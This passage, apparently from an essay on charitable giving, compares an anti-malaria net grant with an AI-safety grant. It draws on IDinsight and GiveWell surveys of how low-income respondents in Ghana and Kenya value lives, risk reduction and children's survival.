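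The poor person in the next village might not like being used in this argument. If she has a small child, nets for her own village would help the child far more than safety work would. She prefers the safety grant only because the donor's other option is nets for somebody else. She might reasonably complain to the charity about where it sends its nets, and that complaint would be much stronger than her claim to safety work.

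A donor who adds up claims but counts only people in extreme poverty would still choose the safety grant in the example. It averts 811 expected deaths among them, while the nets avert 180 after adjusting for survival dependence. If the safety grant were a tenth as effective as assumed, it would avert 81, and she would choose the nets. So even a donor who counts only the extreme poor still has to decide whether to add up small claims and how much a safety grant achieves.

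### What aid recipients would choose

Donors could ask the recipients which grant they prefer. The closest evidence comes from a 2019 study by IDinsight, a research organisation. GiveWell funded the study to find out how people like its beneficiaries value lives against income. IDinsight's staff interviewed 1,820 people on low incomes in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. *Lessons from applying value of statistical life and alternate methods* reports that the staff asked them how much they would pay to lower their own and their children's risk of death.

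Their answers imply a value of a statistical life between $66,795 and $90,453, adjusted for local prices. This is the value they place on a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one death.

At those values, the average covered person would pay about $30 to $41 for the reduction that a net makes in her risk of death, and 7 to 9 cents for the reduction that the safety grant makes. The gap is again 450 to one because the calculation assumes that she values the same fall in risk equally whether the threat is malaria or AI. The amounts are also based on what people told interviewers they would pay, and nobody had to pay them.

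The interviewers also asked people to imagine themselves as decision-makers in their community. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, respondents chose between programmes that saved people of different ages, and between saving lives and handing out cash. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash* puts the value of averting the death of a child under five at $38,000 to $115,000 across three estimates, more than extrapolations from rich countries predict. In IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019), respondents consistently valued the lives of children under five above those of older people.

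A preference for saving young children favours nets. If a young child's death counted twice as much as anyone else's, the 200 deaths that the nets avert would count as 350, because three quarters of them are young children's. The 200 expected deaths that the safety grant averts in the pool would count as only 230, because the grant protects people of every age equally.

GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) reports that about 38 per cent of respondents chose to avert child deaths whatever extra consumption the interviewer offered, up to $10 million. GiveWell says that its estimates depend heavily on how it treats these answers, and it has paid IDinsight to review and pilot better methods. The answers are hard to apply to the donor's choice, because both grants are meant to save lives. Someone who would never exchange a child's life for cash might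 also refuse to exchange it for a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody, or might see that chance as another way of saving children. IDinsight's *Inside participants' responses* (2019) describes widely varying reasons for choosing lives over cash.

The respondents also weren't necessarily people whom GiveWell's charities help. IDinsight chose them to resemble those people, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey* (2019). A survey closer to the donor's problem would offer a district the choice between nets for its children and a one-in-a-million reduction in everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Respondents who knew their own village was on the list for nets would have good reason to choose them. Those who didn't know would have to trust the donor's one-in-a-million estimate, for which she can't show them any evidence.
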